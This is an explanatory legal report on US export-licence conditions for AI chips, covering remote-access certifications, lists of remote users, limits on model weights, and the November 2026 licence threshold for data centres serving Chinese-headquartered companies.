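# No-remote-access conditions in AI chip export licences: what buyers must do and how compliance could be checked

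## How AI chips are licensed for export and why rented access is a separate matter

A no-remote-access condition bars certain kinds of users, such as military users or companies on a US government blacklist, from using exported AI chips over a network. It is a term in a US export licence, or in a contract that a seller writes to satisfy such a licence. The name is misleading, because the buyer is nearly always free to rent the chips to others. These conditions exist because people can use an accelerator (a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H200) without owning it. Cloud companies rent accelerators by the hour to customers who may live in another country.

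The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces export licences under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These regulations cover goods and technology with both civil and military uses. They deal mainly with items that cross borders, and a chip does not cross a border when someone rents access to it.

### The licence and the parties to it

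An export licence permits one described transaction, in which a named exporter sends a set quantity of specified goods to a named recipient for a stated use. Whether an accelerator needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS publishes review policies so that exporters know in advance how it will treat an application. An applicant should expect a refusal under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review BIS and other agencies weigh the facts of each application.

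Applications to ship the H200 to China used to face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review when they are exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. To qualify for this review, applicants must supply certifications, some of them about remote users. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result.

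Suppose a US chip company sells accelerators to a distributor, which builds them into servers. The distributor sells the servers to a cloud company in Shenzhen, which rents them to a software developer. The applicant is the exporter that asks BIS for the licence and certifies the facts in the application, and could be either the chip company or the distributor. The cloud company is the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that finally receives the chips. It provides infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning it rents out computing power over a network. The software developer is a remote end user, who uses the chips without possessing them.

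The developer has an agreement with the cloud company and usually none with the exporter, let alone with BIS. So the applicant, which answers to BIS, knows less about who will log in than the cloud company abroad does. The January 2026 rule therefore requires the applicant to get the names of certain remote users from the ultimate consignee, or from any other party to the transaction who knows them.

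The government sets licence conditions, so the seller and buyer cannot agree to waive them as they can the price, delivery and warranty terms of a sales contract. Breaking a condition violates the EAR, which can bring fines and, for wilful breaches, criminal charges. But a condition in a licence held by an American company is of little use if the staff of a data centre in Shenzhen have never read it. Exporters therefore copy the conditions into the sales contract, so that the consignee also has a duty to the seller and the seller has a right to ask questions.

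### Measuring a chip

How BIS treats an application turns largely on the power of the chip, which the EAR express as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and the matrix arithmetic of neural networks is mostly this step repeated. The formula includes the 2 because chip makers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. If the formula left it out, a chip could look more powerful merely by working on shorter, less precise numbers.

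The H200's figures come from its maker's data sheet. For 8-bit numbers NVIDIA (2023) listed 3,958 trillion operations per second, with a footnote: "With sparsity." Sparsity is a shortcut by which the chip skips zeros in specially prepared matrices, and it doubles the nominal rate. The EAR count ordinary, dense matrices, so the figure has to be halved, to 1,979. That number already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so it stands for the whole of "2 × MacTOPS", and the rest is one multiplication:

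1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The 16-bit figures give the same answer, since the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. The NVL version of the H200 is somewhat slower. NVIDIA lists it at 3,341 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, which works out to 13,364 TPP.

The January 2026 rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Overlooking the footnote would give a TPP of 31,664, which is above the limit. Because TPP adds up across chips, regulators can also use it to measure a whole data centre. A November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. A customer would pass it with 758 H200s, which would need 95 servers of eight chips each.

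### What happens in a remote session

Take a data centre in Norway that has lawfully bought H200s, and a customer in Shanghai that wants to train a model.

1. An engineer in Shanghai opens an account with the data centre's operator and logs in over an encrypted connection.
2. She uploads her program and her training data.
3. She submits a job. Scheduling software in Norway finds free accelerators and assigns the job to them.
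4. The accelerators run the program, for minutes or for weeks.
5. She downloads the result. If she was running a finished model, this may be text or images. If she was training one, it is the model weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model has learned and that anyone with suitable hardware can then run.

Data crossed the border twice, but the chips stayed in Norway. The control on shipment applied when the chips left for Norway, and it depended on who would receive them and where. The exporter had answered both questions truthfully before the engineer logged in. If her company had ordered the same chips for itself, the exporter would have needed a licence, because the EAR already required one for advanced chips going to any company headquartered in China, regardless of the delivery address.

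The fifth step matters most for training, because closing the account does not bring back weights that are already in Shanghai. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, gave certain model weights their own classification in the EAR. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) that BIS removed that classification in November 2026.

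### The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing. BIS replied on 13 January 2009 with an advisory opinion, its written answer to such questions (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). It reasoned that exporting means sending a commodity, software or technology, and that a company renting out computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The service is therefore not subject to the EAR, and the provider has no duty under them to ask a customer's nationality.

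BIS attached some limits. If the provider also sends the customer a program needed to connect, that is an export unless the program is publicly available or otherwise outside the EAR. Sending non-public manuals or technical help is also an export.

The company had also asked who exports the results of the computation. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control sending items abroad on behalf of a main beneficiary of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the foreign user is the main beneficiary but cannot be the exporter because it is not in the United States. The provider is in the United States but is not the main beneficiary, so it is not the exporter either, unless it acts as the user's agent. On this reading, the fifth step of the session, when the valuable results leave the country, ordinarily has no exporter.

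Five years later, another company asked about online shops where customers use a program on the seller's server without downloading it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning. The software is not exported, because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. Technology might still be exported in the process. But BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence, even when the users were foreign governments and the program on the American server was encryption software that the EAR restrict for such customers.

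Export law has always placed some limits on renting. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts what US persons may do for others, whether or not anything is exported. In 2009 BIS confirmed that this section covers cloud services. A US provider needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider cannot avoid the requirement by choosing not to consider how its service will be used. The test is still demanding for a business that, according to the company's letter to BIS, cannot see what programs its customers run. In May 2025 BIS applied similar reasoning to AI, warning that an exporter might need a licence to ship chips to a cloud provider if the exporter knew that the provider would train models for companies headquartered in China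 or other arms-embargoed countries, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

None of this covered ordinary commercial training. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concluded that until November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence. The software trade association BSA (2023) relied on that position when BIS was considering restrictions on remote access to AI chips, citing the 2009 and 2014 opinions as the agency's settled view.

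The two letters were a weak basis for an industry of this size. Each is a few pages long and covers facts that one company described, and BIS warned in 2009 that different facts could lead to different obligations. Neither letter dealt with training AI models. They established only that the service is not an export, and did not prevent BIS from attaching conditions to the machine.

### Three ways to reach the remote user

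In 2009, some computers left the US under License Exception APP, a standing permission to ship certain machines without an individual licence, on terms that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them in person or over a network. BIS wrote that year that if a cloud provider received a computer on those terms, or under a licence with similar ones, the limits on access still applied, even though the provider's service was outside the EAR. The January 2026 certifications also let an exporter ship goods in return for accepting a limit on who will use them. The applicant must confirm that no restricted party will get remote access to the chips. Restricted parties are mainly military or military-intelligence users and parties under US sanctions or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist.

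However, the 2009 letter contains an exception. The company had argued that nobody can tell which customer used which computer in a cloud where software spreads work over whatever machines are free. BIS agreed that the access limits in License Exception APP did not apply in such a case. This exception seems unlikely to free an AI data centre from a licence condition just because it pools its licensed chips with others. BIS was interpreting one paragraph of one licence exception, and a large training job usually keeps the same accelerators for its whole run, which the scheduling software can log. The certification in the January 2026 rule has no exception for pooled systems.

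A no-remote-access condition applies only to chips that needed an export licence, and the Norwegian data centre's supplier may not have needed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed that case with a rule on what the chips may be used for. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a large volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 (the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China), or to their subsidiaries abroad. BIS called this a "logical extension of existing controls".

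The duty applies to the hardware, so BIS did not have to declare that computing services are exports, and Wiley's lawyers read the rule as narrowing the old opinions without overturning them. The EAR also treat a change in a chip's end use or end user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can need a licence even if the chip does not move. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule therefore also covers an operator that starts serving such customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived, even if it had no part in the original sale.

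Sellers can also limit remote use through their own terms of sale, without any instruction from BIS. These terms can go further than the law and can cover chips that need no licence. But they depend on the seller's willingness to enforce them against a paying customer, and a breach is a matter between the two companies unless it also violates the EAR.

Which users are barred depends on how they get access to the chips. Suppose the company in Shanghai is an ordinary commercial firm, on no blacklist and with no military ties. If it rents H200s from a cloud company in China that bought them under the January rule, the applicant must list it for BIS, but the certification does not bar it. If it rents 500 H200s in a Norwegian data centre with no other such customers, the total is about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the November threshold, so the new end-use rule requires no licence. Renting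 800 would require one. A Chinese military user, by contrast, may not have remote access to any H200 exported to China under the January certification.

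## What a Chinese buyer must promise under the January 2026 rule

Under the January 2026 rule, an American company, rather than the Chinese buyer, certifies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how a data centre in China will be run. BIS's *Part 748*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on licence applications, allows only a person in the United States to apply for a licence to export goods from there, and the applicant must normally be the exporter. The company relies mostly on what the buyer tells it about the data centre.

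The buyer makes its own promises to the exporter, but US law still applies to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 750*, on issuing licences, requires the exporter to tell the buyer which conditions apply to it. If the application contained a false or misleading statement, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. BIS's *Part 764*, on enforcement, forbids anyone to mislead a US agency "indirectly through any other person". A buyer that gives the exporter a false customer list can therefore break US law, and risk penalties, even if it never writes to BIS.

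### What the exporter files, and when

The certifications are in paragraph (dd)(1) of supplement no. 2 to part 748. They apply to chips below the rule's limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must also show that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users, and that an independent US laboratory will test every shipment. For each chip model, it must show that the computing power it sends to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to US customers.

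Five of the nine items concern remote use or the security of the site.

| Item | What the applicant must do | Who supplies the facts |
|---|---|---|
| (iv) Access ban | Confirm that no restricted party will get remote access, and that the chips are not for military or weapons use | Not specified; in practice, largely the buyer |
| (v) KYC | Obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and send it to BIS | The ultimate consignee |
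| (vi) User list | List the intended remote users with ties to eight countries | The ultimate consignee, or another party to the transaction that knows them |
| (vii) Weights and algorithms | If the buyer or end user rents out computing power, verify that it will respect limits on what it trains | The applicant, asking the consignee "if necessary" |
| (viii) Physical security | Describe the consignee's physical security | Not specified; in practice, the buyer |

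For all five, the exporter either includes the certification in its application or commits to submitting it before the chips leave the United States. If it does neither, or leaves out an item, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. If the certification is complete, BIS reviews the application case by case and can still refuse it.

Read literally, the option to file the user list late would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approve a licence before learning who the remote users are. But BIS wrote in the rule's preamble that agencies will base their decisions on the information they receive during the application process, and they can ask for the names before deciding.

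### Whether Chinese-owned companies qualify

Some lawyers doubted that most Chinese companies could use the rule. The law firm Fenwick wrote in *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) that the old presumption of denial still applies to any party whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is in Macau or Country Group D:5, even if the party itself is located in China. On that reading, a German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai could qualify, but a cloud company from Shenzhen could not. Another firm, ArentFox Schiff, made a similar statement in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026), but also expected licences for Chinese customers.

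The doubt comes from a sentence in the preamble that keeps the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, "including" those located elsewhere, which implies that it also covers those at home. But the regulation itself grants case-by-case review to exports for end users located in China or Macau, wherever their headquarters are, and applies the presumption of denial to "all other applications". A Shenzhen company is located in China, so its application gets case-by-case review.

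The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also reads the rule as making end users in China and Macau eligible, but not Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, such as in Singapore. This is the better reading because the text of a regulation normally prevails over its preamble. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), also refers to "the Chinese purchaser" and to approved customers in China.

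### Whom the buyer must keep out

Covington (2026), another law firm, explains that the access ban covers parties whose property the US Treasury has blocked under certain sanctions and parties on the Entity List. The ban also covers military and military-intelligence end users. The EAR defines military end users to include the armed forces, the national police and any organisation whose work is meant to support military uses. No published list names every military end user, so a buyer cannot identify them all just by checking customers' names against a database.

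The applicant must confirm that none of these parties "will be granted remote access to the items". The sentence has no end date, lacks the usual qualifier "to the best of the applicant's knowledge", and doesn't specify who does the granting. So if the cloud company rents chips to a reseller, and the reseller rents them to a listed company, a restricted party has been granted access and the exporter's statement has turned out to be wrong. A hacker who breaks in has not been granted access in any ordinary sense of the word.

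The set of restricted parties also changes. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. BIS suspended the rule less than two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can rent licensed chips unless it is restricted on other grounds, such as being a military end user. If the suspension lapses, many such subsidiaries will immediately become restricted parties. The certification is not limited to parties that were restricted on the date of the licence, so the natural reading is that a customer who becomes restricted later must then lose access.

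### What the screening must cover

The KYC procedures must cover more than the access ban does. They must prevent remote access by the "end uses or end users" that item (iv) describes, which also mentions military uses and work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. For example, a civilian chemical company that is on no list and has no military customers is not one of the four kinds of party in the access ban. But if one of its projects would help somebody make a chemical weapon, the cloud company's KYC procedures should still keep that project off the chips.

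The gap between the two items may be small on paper, because the applicant also confirms that the chips are "not for" weapons uses, and BIS could say that chips rented out for weapons work are for such a use. The items still differ in daily practice. A provider can check a name against the Entity List in seconds, but to screen for uses it has to ask what a customer plans to run and judge whether the answer is believable.

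The regulation requires a description of the procedures but sets no minimum standard for them. The preamble calls for "rigorous" procedures and for the application to "clearly enumerate" them, but the rule does not define KYC, fix the share of ownership that a provider must trace, or state how often it must screen customers again. A cloud company can supply a description whether it checks passports or email addresses. BIS then decides whether the procedures are good enough. The terms of these procedures were later disputed.

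The law firm Morgan Lewis suggested user verification, geo-fencing (blocking connections by location), and policies that block logins by, or data transfers to, users in the countries the rule names. The last suggestion goes beyond the rule, which requires the exporter to list such users and bars them only if they are restricted parties. China is one of the named countries, so a cloud company in Shenzhen that blocked every user there would have hardly any customers left. More usefully, the firm advises exporters to get written assurances from the buyer but warns that, judging by recent enforcement cases, these do not protect an exporter that overlooks red flags contradicting them.

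The physical-security item is even looser. The applicant "must describe" the consignee's physical security, but the rule specifies no particular measures, such as guards, cameras or inventories. Locks and inventories help with remote access only indirectly, by making it harder to move chips to a site where nobody screens users. Although the item is headed "Security demonstration", it does not require a description of network security, the protection that would stop an outsider from logging in with a stolen password.

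### The list of remote users

The applicant must give BIS a list of "any intended" remote end users of IaaS who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or who have their headquarters or ultimate parent there. This set of countries is smaller than Country Group D:5, which also includes Myanmar, for example. The applicant must list the Shanghai office of a German carmaker because of its location, and the Berlin office of a Chinese games company because of its parent, but does not have to list the carmaker's head office in Germany.

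The January list has no size threshold, so it includes even a customer who rents one chip for an hour. The November 2026 rule on data centres, by contrast, applies only above 12,000,000 TPP. For a cloud company that sells mainly within China, the January list is close to a full customer register for the licensed chips. The names should at least not become public, since under Part 748 the Commerce Department does not publish information from licence applications without a senior official's approval.

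It is less clear who counts as an IaaS user. The rule opens a single quotation mark before "Infrastructure-as-a-Service", which in the EAR usually marks a term defined nearby, but the notes that follow define only two kinds of bandwidth. In the industry, IaaS normally means that customers rent machines and choose what to run on them. The preamble uses the term more broadly, to include "AI model training and inference", and inference means running a finished model. If selling answers from a finished model is IaaS, each of the service's users in China would belong on the list, which is hardly workable for a service with millions of accounts.

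The list covers users who were "intended" when the exporter filed, so it would omit a customer who signs up six months after the chips arrive. The item does not require anyone to send BIS a new list, but the EAR's general rules partly fill this gap. Under Part 764, every statement made to BIS is "deemed to be continuing in effect", and whoever made it must notify BIS in writing, immediately, on learning that a "material fact or intention" has changed or may change.

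The case for treating a new customer as a material change, and so updating the list, seems stronger than the case against. BIS asks for the names so that it and other agencies can review them before deciding. If the list never had to change, a buyer could name ten harmless customers, receive the chips and then replace all ten. An exporter could still argue that it truthfully listed the users intended in March and so has nothing to correct in September, and that one more software company among several hundred would not have changed BIS's decision.

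BIS might also treat an unlisted remote user as a change of party. Under Part 750, a licence covers the end uses and parties described in the application, and the holder needs a replacement licence for any change except certain minor ones, such as a lower price or a new address for the consignee in the same country. However, a cloud customer never buys or receives a chip, so it is not obviously a party to the export.

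Even if the duty to update exists, it begins only when the person who made the statement learns of the change, and the exporter learns of a new customer only if the buyer reports it. The duty may also fall on the buyer, because it applies to "every person who has made any representation", but it is unclear from the text whether a statement to a seller counts. Morgan Lewis suggests that exporters consider asking for periodic certifications that no forbidden user has had access. To keep the list current, these certifications would also have to include new names.

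### Model weights and trained algorithms

Item (vii) covers what people make with the chips, and applies only "if the ultimate consignee or end user" provides IaaS. It does not stop a Chinese AI laboratory that buys H200s for its own researchers, and rents none out, from handing over the weights it trains. The access ban and the bar on military and weapons uses still apply to the laboratory.

If the buyer does rent out chips, the applicant must verify three things about "the ultimate consignee or any Infrastructure-as-a-Service end user":

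1. They comply with item (iv), which contains the access ban.
2. They will not pass model weights trained on the chips to a recipient "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization from BIS".
3. They will not "directly or indirectly" give a party described in item (iv) remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

An applicant cannot "verify" statements about the future, such as that a start-up will not sell its model weights, so it can only collect promises and judge whether they are credible. It is also uncertain whose promises the applicant needs. Because the clause says "or", one could argue that the cloud company's promise is enough. Fenwick reads the clause as covering both the recipient and any IaaS end user, which makes more sense, since the customers train most of the models. On that reading, an exporter would need commitments from companies with which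 it has no contract.

A second "or", in the weights clause, can be read two ways. The clause could permit a transfer when either the recipient appears on the licence or BIS has authorised the transfer, or it could require both. Covington reads the clause leniently, saying the recipient may be covered by the licence or by another authorisation. Fenwick mentions only disclosure to BIS. Requiring both would make disclosure pointless, because even a user named on the licence would need separate permission.

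The weights clause also covers more customers than the user list. The exporter need not list customers with no tie to the eight countries, but the clause forbids transfers to "any end user" not disclosed on the licence. Suppose the German carmaker's head office, which the exporter did not have to list, rents chips in Shenzhen, trains a model and downloads it. If a download counts as a transfer, the cloud company has sent weights to an undisclosed end user. The exporter can avoid this problem by naming every training customer, whatever its nationality, though the user-list item does not require this.

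The rule sets no minimum amount of training on the licensed chips before it covers a model's weights. If a developer trained a model for three months on Chinese accelerators and then refined it for a day on H200s, the final weights would be partly the product of licensed chips, and nothing in the text would exempt them.

Some Chinese developers publish their model weights for anyone to download. If a start-up trains a model on rented H200s and posts the weights online, it transfers them to thousands of people not named in any licence. Read literally, the clause makes this a breach unless BIS has authorised the transfer.

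The best counter-argument is that the EAR mostly do not control published technology, and BIS followed that approach when it briefly controlled model weights directly. A legal alert on Mondaq, which republishes law firms' notes, describes the AI Diffusion Rule as a control on certain closed-weight models. Part 748, as it stood in May 2026, also used the most advanced published model as a benchmark. A developer could ask BIS to confirm that its model was not controlled because training it had taken less computation than a model as advanced as that one would need.

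None of this clearly helps the start-up. The January clause is a promise that an exporter makes to get a licence for chips, not a control on the weights themselves. BIS has long held that it may attach limits to an exported computer even when the service the computer provides is outside the EAR. The same logic would let it limit what people do with weights that are outside the EAR. The alerts by Covington, Morgan Lewis, Fenwick and ArentFox Schiff do not discuss open weights, so the question is unsettled. An exporter whose buyer serves open-weight developers would be wise to ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which the agency has 30 days to give under Part 750.

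Publishing a model fits the algorithm clause less well. A military institute that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines has a copy of the model, not remote access to it. If another company hosts the published model and the institute logs in there, the start-up may have provided access "indirectly", but that is a very broad reading of the word. ArentFox Schiff's summary refers only to "access", which would cover the downloaded copy too, but the regulation includes the word "remote".

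**Public chatbots.** Suppose the start-up keeps its weights private but offers the model as a free chatbot, and a military research institute opens an account. The algorithm clause appears to cover this, because a restricted party has remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. The clause has no exception for services open to the public or for operators that did not know who the user was. The chips the chatbot runs on make no difference, because the clause depends on which chips were used to train the model.

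There are reasons to read it more narrowly. To "provide" someone with access may imply a decision to serve them, and no screening stops every user who gives a false name. The literal reading also produces strange results. An online shop that trained its product recommendations on licensed chips would be in breach as soon as the institute ordered printer paper from it. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted such commercial recommender systems in its November rule because they "do not pose the same national security threat", but the January rule has no such exemption.

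If the chatbot also runs on the licensed H200s, the access ban could apply too, depending on whether typing a message into a chatbot counts as remote access to a chip. The user doesn't choose the program and sees only text, which suggests that it doesn't count, but the preamble's mention of inference suggests that it does. Covington and Fenwick restate the algorithm clause without saying whether it covers public services. A cautious operator would require accounts, screen corporate ones and close those it can trace to a restricted party, though only BIS can say whether that is enough.

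The clause on trained algorithms refers to "a party described in" item (iv), which describes weapons end users as well as the four kinds of party in the access ban. The clause may therefore bar more parties from a trained algorithm than the access ban bars from the chips.

### One cloud company and four would-be users

A cloud company in Shenzhen orders H200s from an American exporter. The company is not on any list and has no military business. It plans to use some of the chips and rent out the rest. Four groups want to use the chips.

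The company's own engineers log in from an office across town. The exporter does not have to list them, even though they work remotely, because they work for the ultimate consignee, which the application already names, and are not customers of a rental service. The ban on military and weapons uses still applies to their work, so they could not use these chips to build software for the navy. Because the company also rents out computing power, the limits on weights and algorithms cover the models its own engineers train. Those limits would not apply to a company that bought the same chips only for its own use.

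A start-up in Hangzhou wants to train a translation model. It has no military ties and no listed owner, so it may use the chips. The cloud company screens the start-up and gives its name to the exporter, which adds it to the list for BIS. Once the start-up is disclosed in the licence, it may download its model's weights, at least on the lenient reading of the weights clause. If it wants to sell the weights to a phone maker, the phone maker must be on the licence or BIS must agree. If the start-up had approached the cloud company only after the licence was granted, the cautious course would be for the cloud company to tell the exporter, and for the exporter to tell BIS, before any weights left the data centre.

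The third applicant is a games studio in Singapore whose parent company is in Guangzhou. The exporter must list the studio because of its parent, and may then let the exports go ahead on the same terms as for the start-up. The studio can therefore rent an H200 from Shenzhen, although it would probably not be allowed to buy one itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that companies abroad with a parent in China need a licence for advanced chips, and BIS would start from a presumption of denial for a shipment to Singapore.

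The last example is a university on the Entity List that wants to use the chips for medical research. It may not, because the access ban has no exception for civilian projects or small jobs. Listing the university as a remote user would not help, because the exporter could not then truthfully confirm that no restricted party will get access. The university also may not use a model over a network if the cloud company trained that model on the chips.

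A doctoral student there who rents a few chips with her own credit card is a harder case. The Entity List names the university, and a student working on a private project is not the university. But if she is running her laboratory's experiments, the university is using the chips through her. The rule does not define the difference, so the cloud company has to distinguish the two cases when it screens customers, using clues such as a university email address or an invoice made out to the laboratory.

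## When a data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies

The January certifications cover chips that exporters send to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company can also rent chips in Norway or Malaysia. Section 744.24 of the EAR, which the November 2026 rule added, is the main provision covering those rentals. It requires a licence for large services to companies headquartered in certain countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications case by case.

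A supplier needs the licence before it ships chips that it knows are for such a service. An operator needs it if it starts such a service with chips it already has. Both can work through the same questions:

1. Is a customer, or its ultimate parent, headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or is the customer acting for such a company? If not, section 744.24 requires no licence.
2. Do these customers together get more than 12,000,000 TPP, counting any linked data centres? If not, it requires no licence.
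3. Do they use the chips only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shopper? If so, it requires no licence.
4. Was the data centre already supplying that much computing power before the rule's publication? If so, the operator has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If not, the supplier needs one before shipping, or the operator needs one before its service passes the threshold.

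The control covers accelerators such as the H200 and the servers and components that contain them. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

### Which customers count

Where a user logs in from does not affect whether they count towards the threshold. The Berlin office of a Chinese games company counts, but a German carmaker's office in Shanghai does not. An exporter would have to list both offices under the January rule.

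BIS expects data centres and exporters to investigate "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. That inquiry is wider than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company or its parent is headquartered. If a Chinese investor holds a tenth of a French company, the operator should find out, but the stake alone does not mean a licence is needed.

The regulation also covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" these companies. Robinson (2026) explains in *Commerce makes overseas data centers answer for who rents their advanced chips* that BIS uses this wording to include go-betweens. A customer with no Chinese owner is covered if the supplier knows that it is acting on behalf of a covered company, by training models for that company, taking part in the training or providing it with models. For example, a supplier needs a licence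 if it knows that a Singaporean start-up is renting 800 H200s in Norway to build a model that a Shanghai company has ordered.

Providing models is the hardest of these to apply. A developer in Paris that trains a model for the world market and later sells access to Chinese firms has provided them with a model, but it probably falls outside the rule because it did not rent the chips on their behalf.

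### Counting to 12 million

An operator passes the threshold with 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each. It needs only 334 of the newer B200s, which fit in 42 eight-chip servers. Nvidia's data sheet for one such server, the DGX B200, lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. That is 9,000 trillion per chip, or 4,500 trillion for dense matrices, and multiplying by 8 bits gives 36,000 TPP per chip.

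The total includes only the computing power that covered companies can use, so a large data centre may serve a few Chinese customers without a licence. But the total also includes linked data centres, even if the link is only digital. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

| Chips available to covered companies | Total TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
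|---|---|---|
| 800 H200s at one site | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 400 H200s at each of two separate sites | 6,332,800 per site | No |
| 400 H200s at each of two linked sites | 12,665,600 | Yes |
| 700 of the 5,000 H200s at one site | 11,082,400 | No |
| 400 H200s and 200 B200s at one site | 13,532,800 | Yes |

An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips between two buildings if its software runs both as one system. Large cloud companies commonly connect their sites this way. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest.

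A customer can still split its business between operators. If a Shanghai company rents 400 H200s from a Norwegian firm and 400 from an unrelated Swedish one, neither data centre exceeds the threshold, although the customer has more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. It is unclear whether the two sites would count as linked if the customer itself connected them for a training run.

It is also not entirely clear that an operator must add together the computing power it provides to different customers. BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. If the threshold applied to each customer separately, ten Chinese companies could rent 700 H200s each from the same data centre without a licence. That would largely defeat the rule's purpose, so an operator would be wise to use the combined total.

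TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer keeps them. Renting 758 H200s exceeds the threshold even for an afternoon, but a customer can rent 757 for a year and stay below it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which do arithmetic about as fast as H200s. 757 H200s would do the same work in about five months. The threshold would slow such a project more than prevent it, though frontier models now need far more computing power than V3 did.

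The exemption for recommender systems depends on what customers run, which operators often cannot see. A Chinese video company might rent 2,000 H200s to choose clips for its viewers, then use them at night to train a language model, which would need a licence. An operator that relies on the exemption should at least get the customer's written commitment to run only recommender systems on the chips, and might also ask for evidence of this.

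### What a supplier has to find out

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if, when it ships the chips, it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide this much computing power to covered companies. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out.

Under the new rule, a supplier is expected to obtain the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. Robinson writes that if the data centre refuses or is unable to supply them, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the supplier has knowledge unless the supplier resolves it. Suppose the Norwegian operator tells an American server maker that its customer list is confidential. The server maker must still ask for the information, but it could accept another form, such as an auditor's confirmation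 that covered companies rent fewer than 758 H200s. BIS would decide whether that resolves the red flag. If the red flag remains, the server maker has to apply for a licence or give up the sale.

A supplier that asked and received a false but believable answer did not have knowledge when it shipped, so the shipment did not breach this section. The operator that gave the answer may have broken the rules on misleading statements, and it needs its own licence for the service.

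Companies further down the supply chain are in much the same position as the first exporter. For many goods, the EAR do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, a principle called *de minimis*. Morrison Foerster explains that resellers cannot rely on this principle if anyone in the supply chain has knowledge of a use that section 744.24 covers. Without this exception, a Taiwanese firm could build American chips into a larger system and argue that the finished product was outside US rules.

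### Services that began earlier and services that grow

A data centre can pass the threshold without buying more chips. For example, the Norwegian operator might rent 600 H200s (about 9.5 million TPP) to a Shanghai company in December and another 200 in March. BIS treats the change as a transfer, so the operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs a licence in March.

The operator could also exceed the threshold by replacing those 600 H200s with 600 B200s, which would raise the total to 21.6 million TPP. If a Chinese group buys a French customer that rents 800 H200s, the operator is then providing more than 12 million TPP to a company with a Chinese parent. The service is the same, but the headquarters test is based on the ultimate parent, so the safer reading is that the operator now needs a licence. Operators therefore have a reason to require customers to report changes of ownership.

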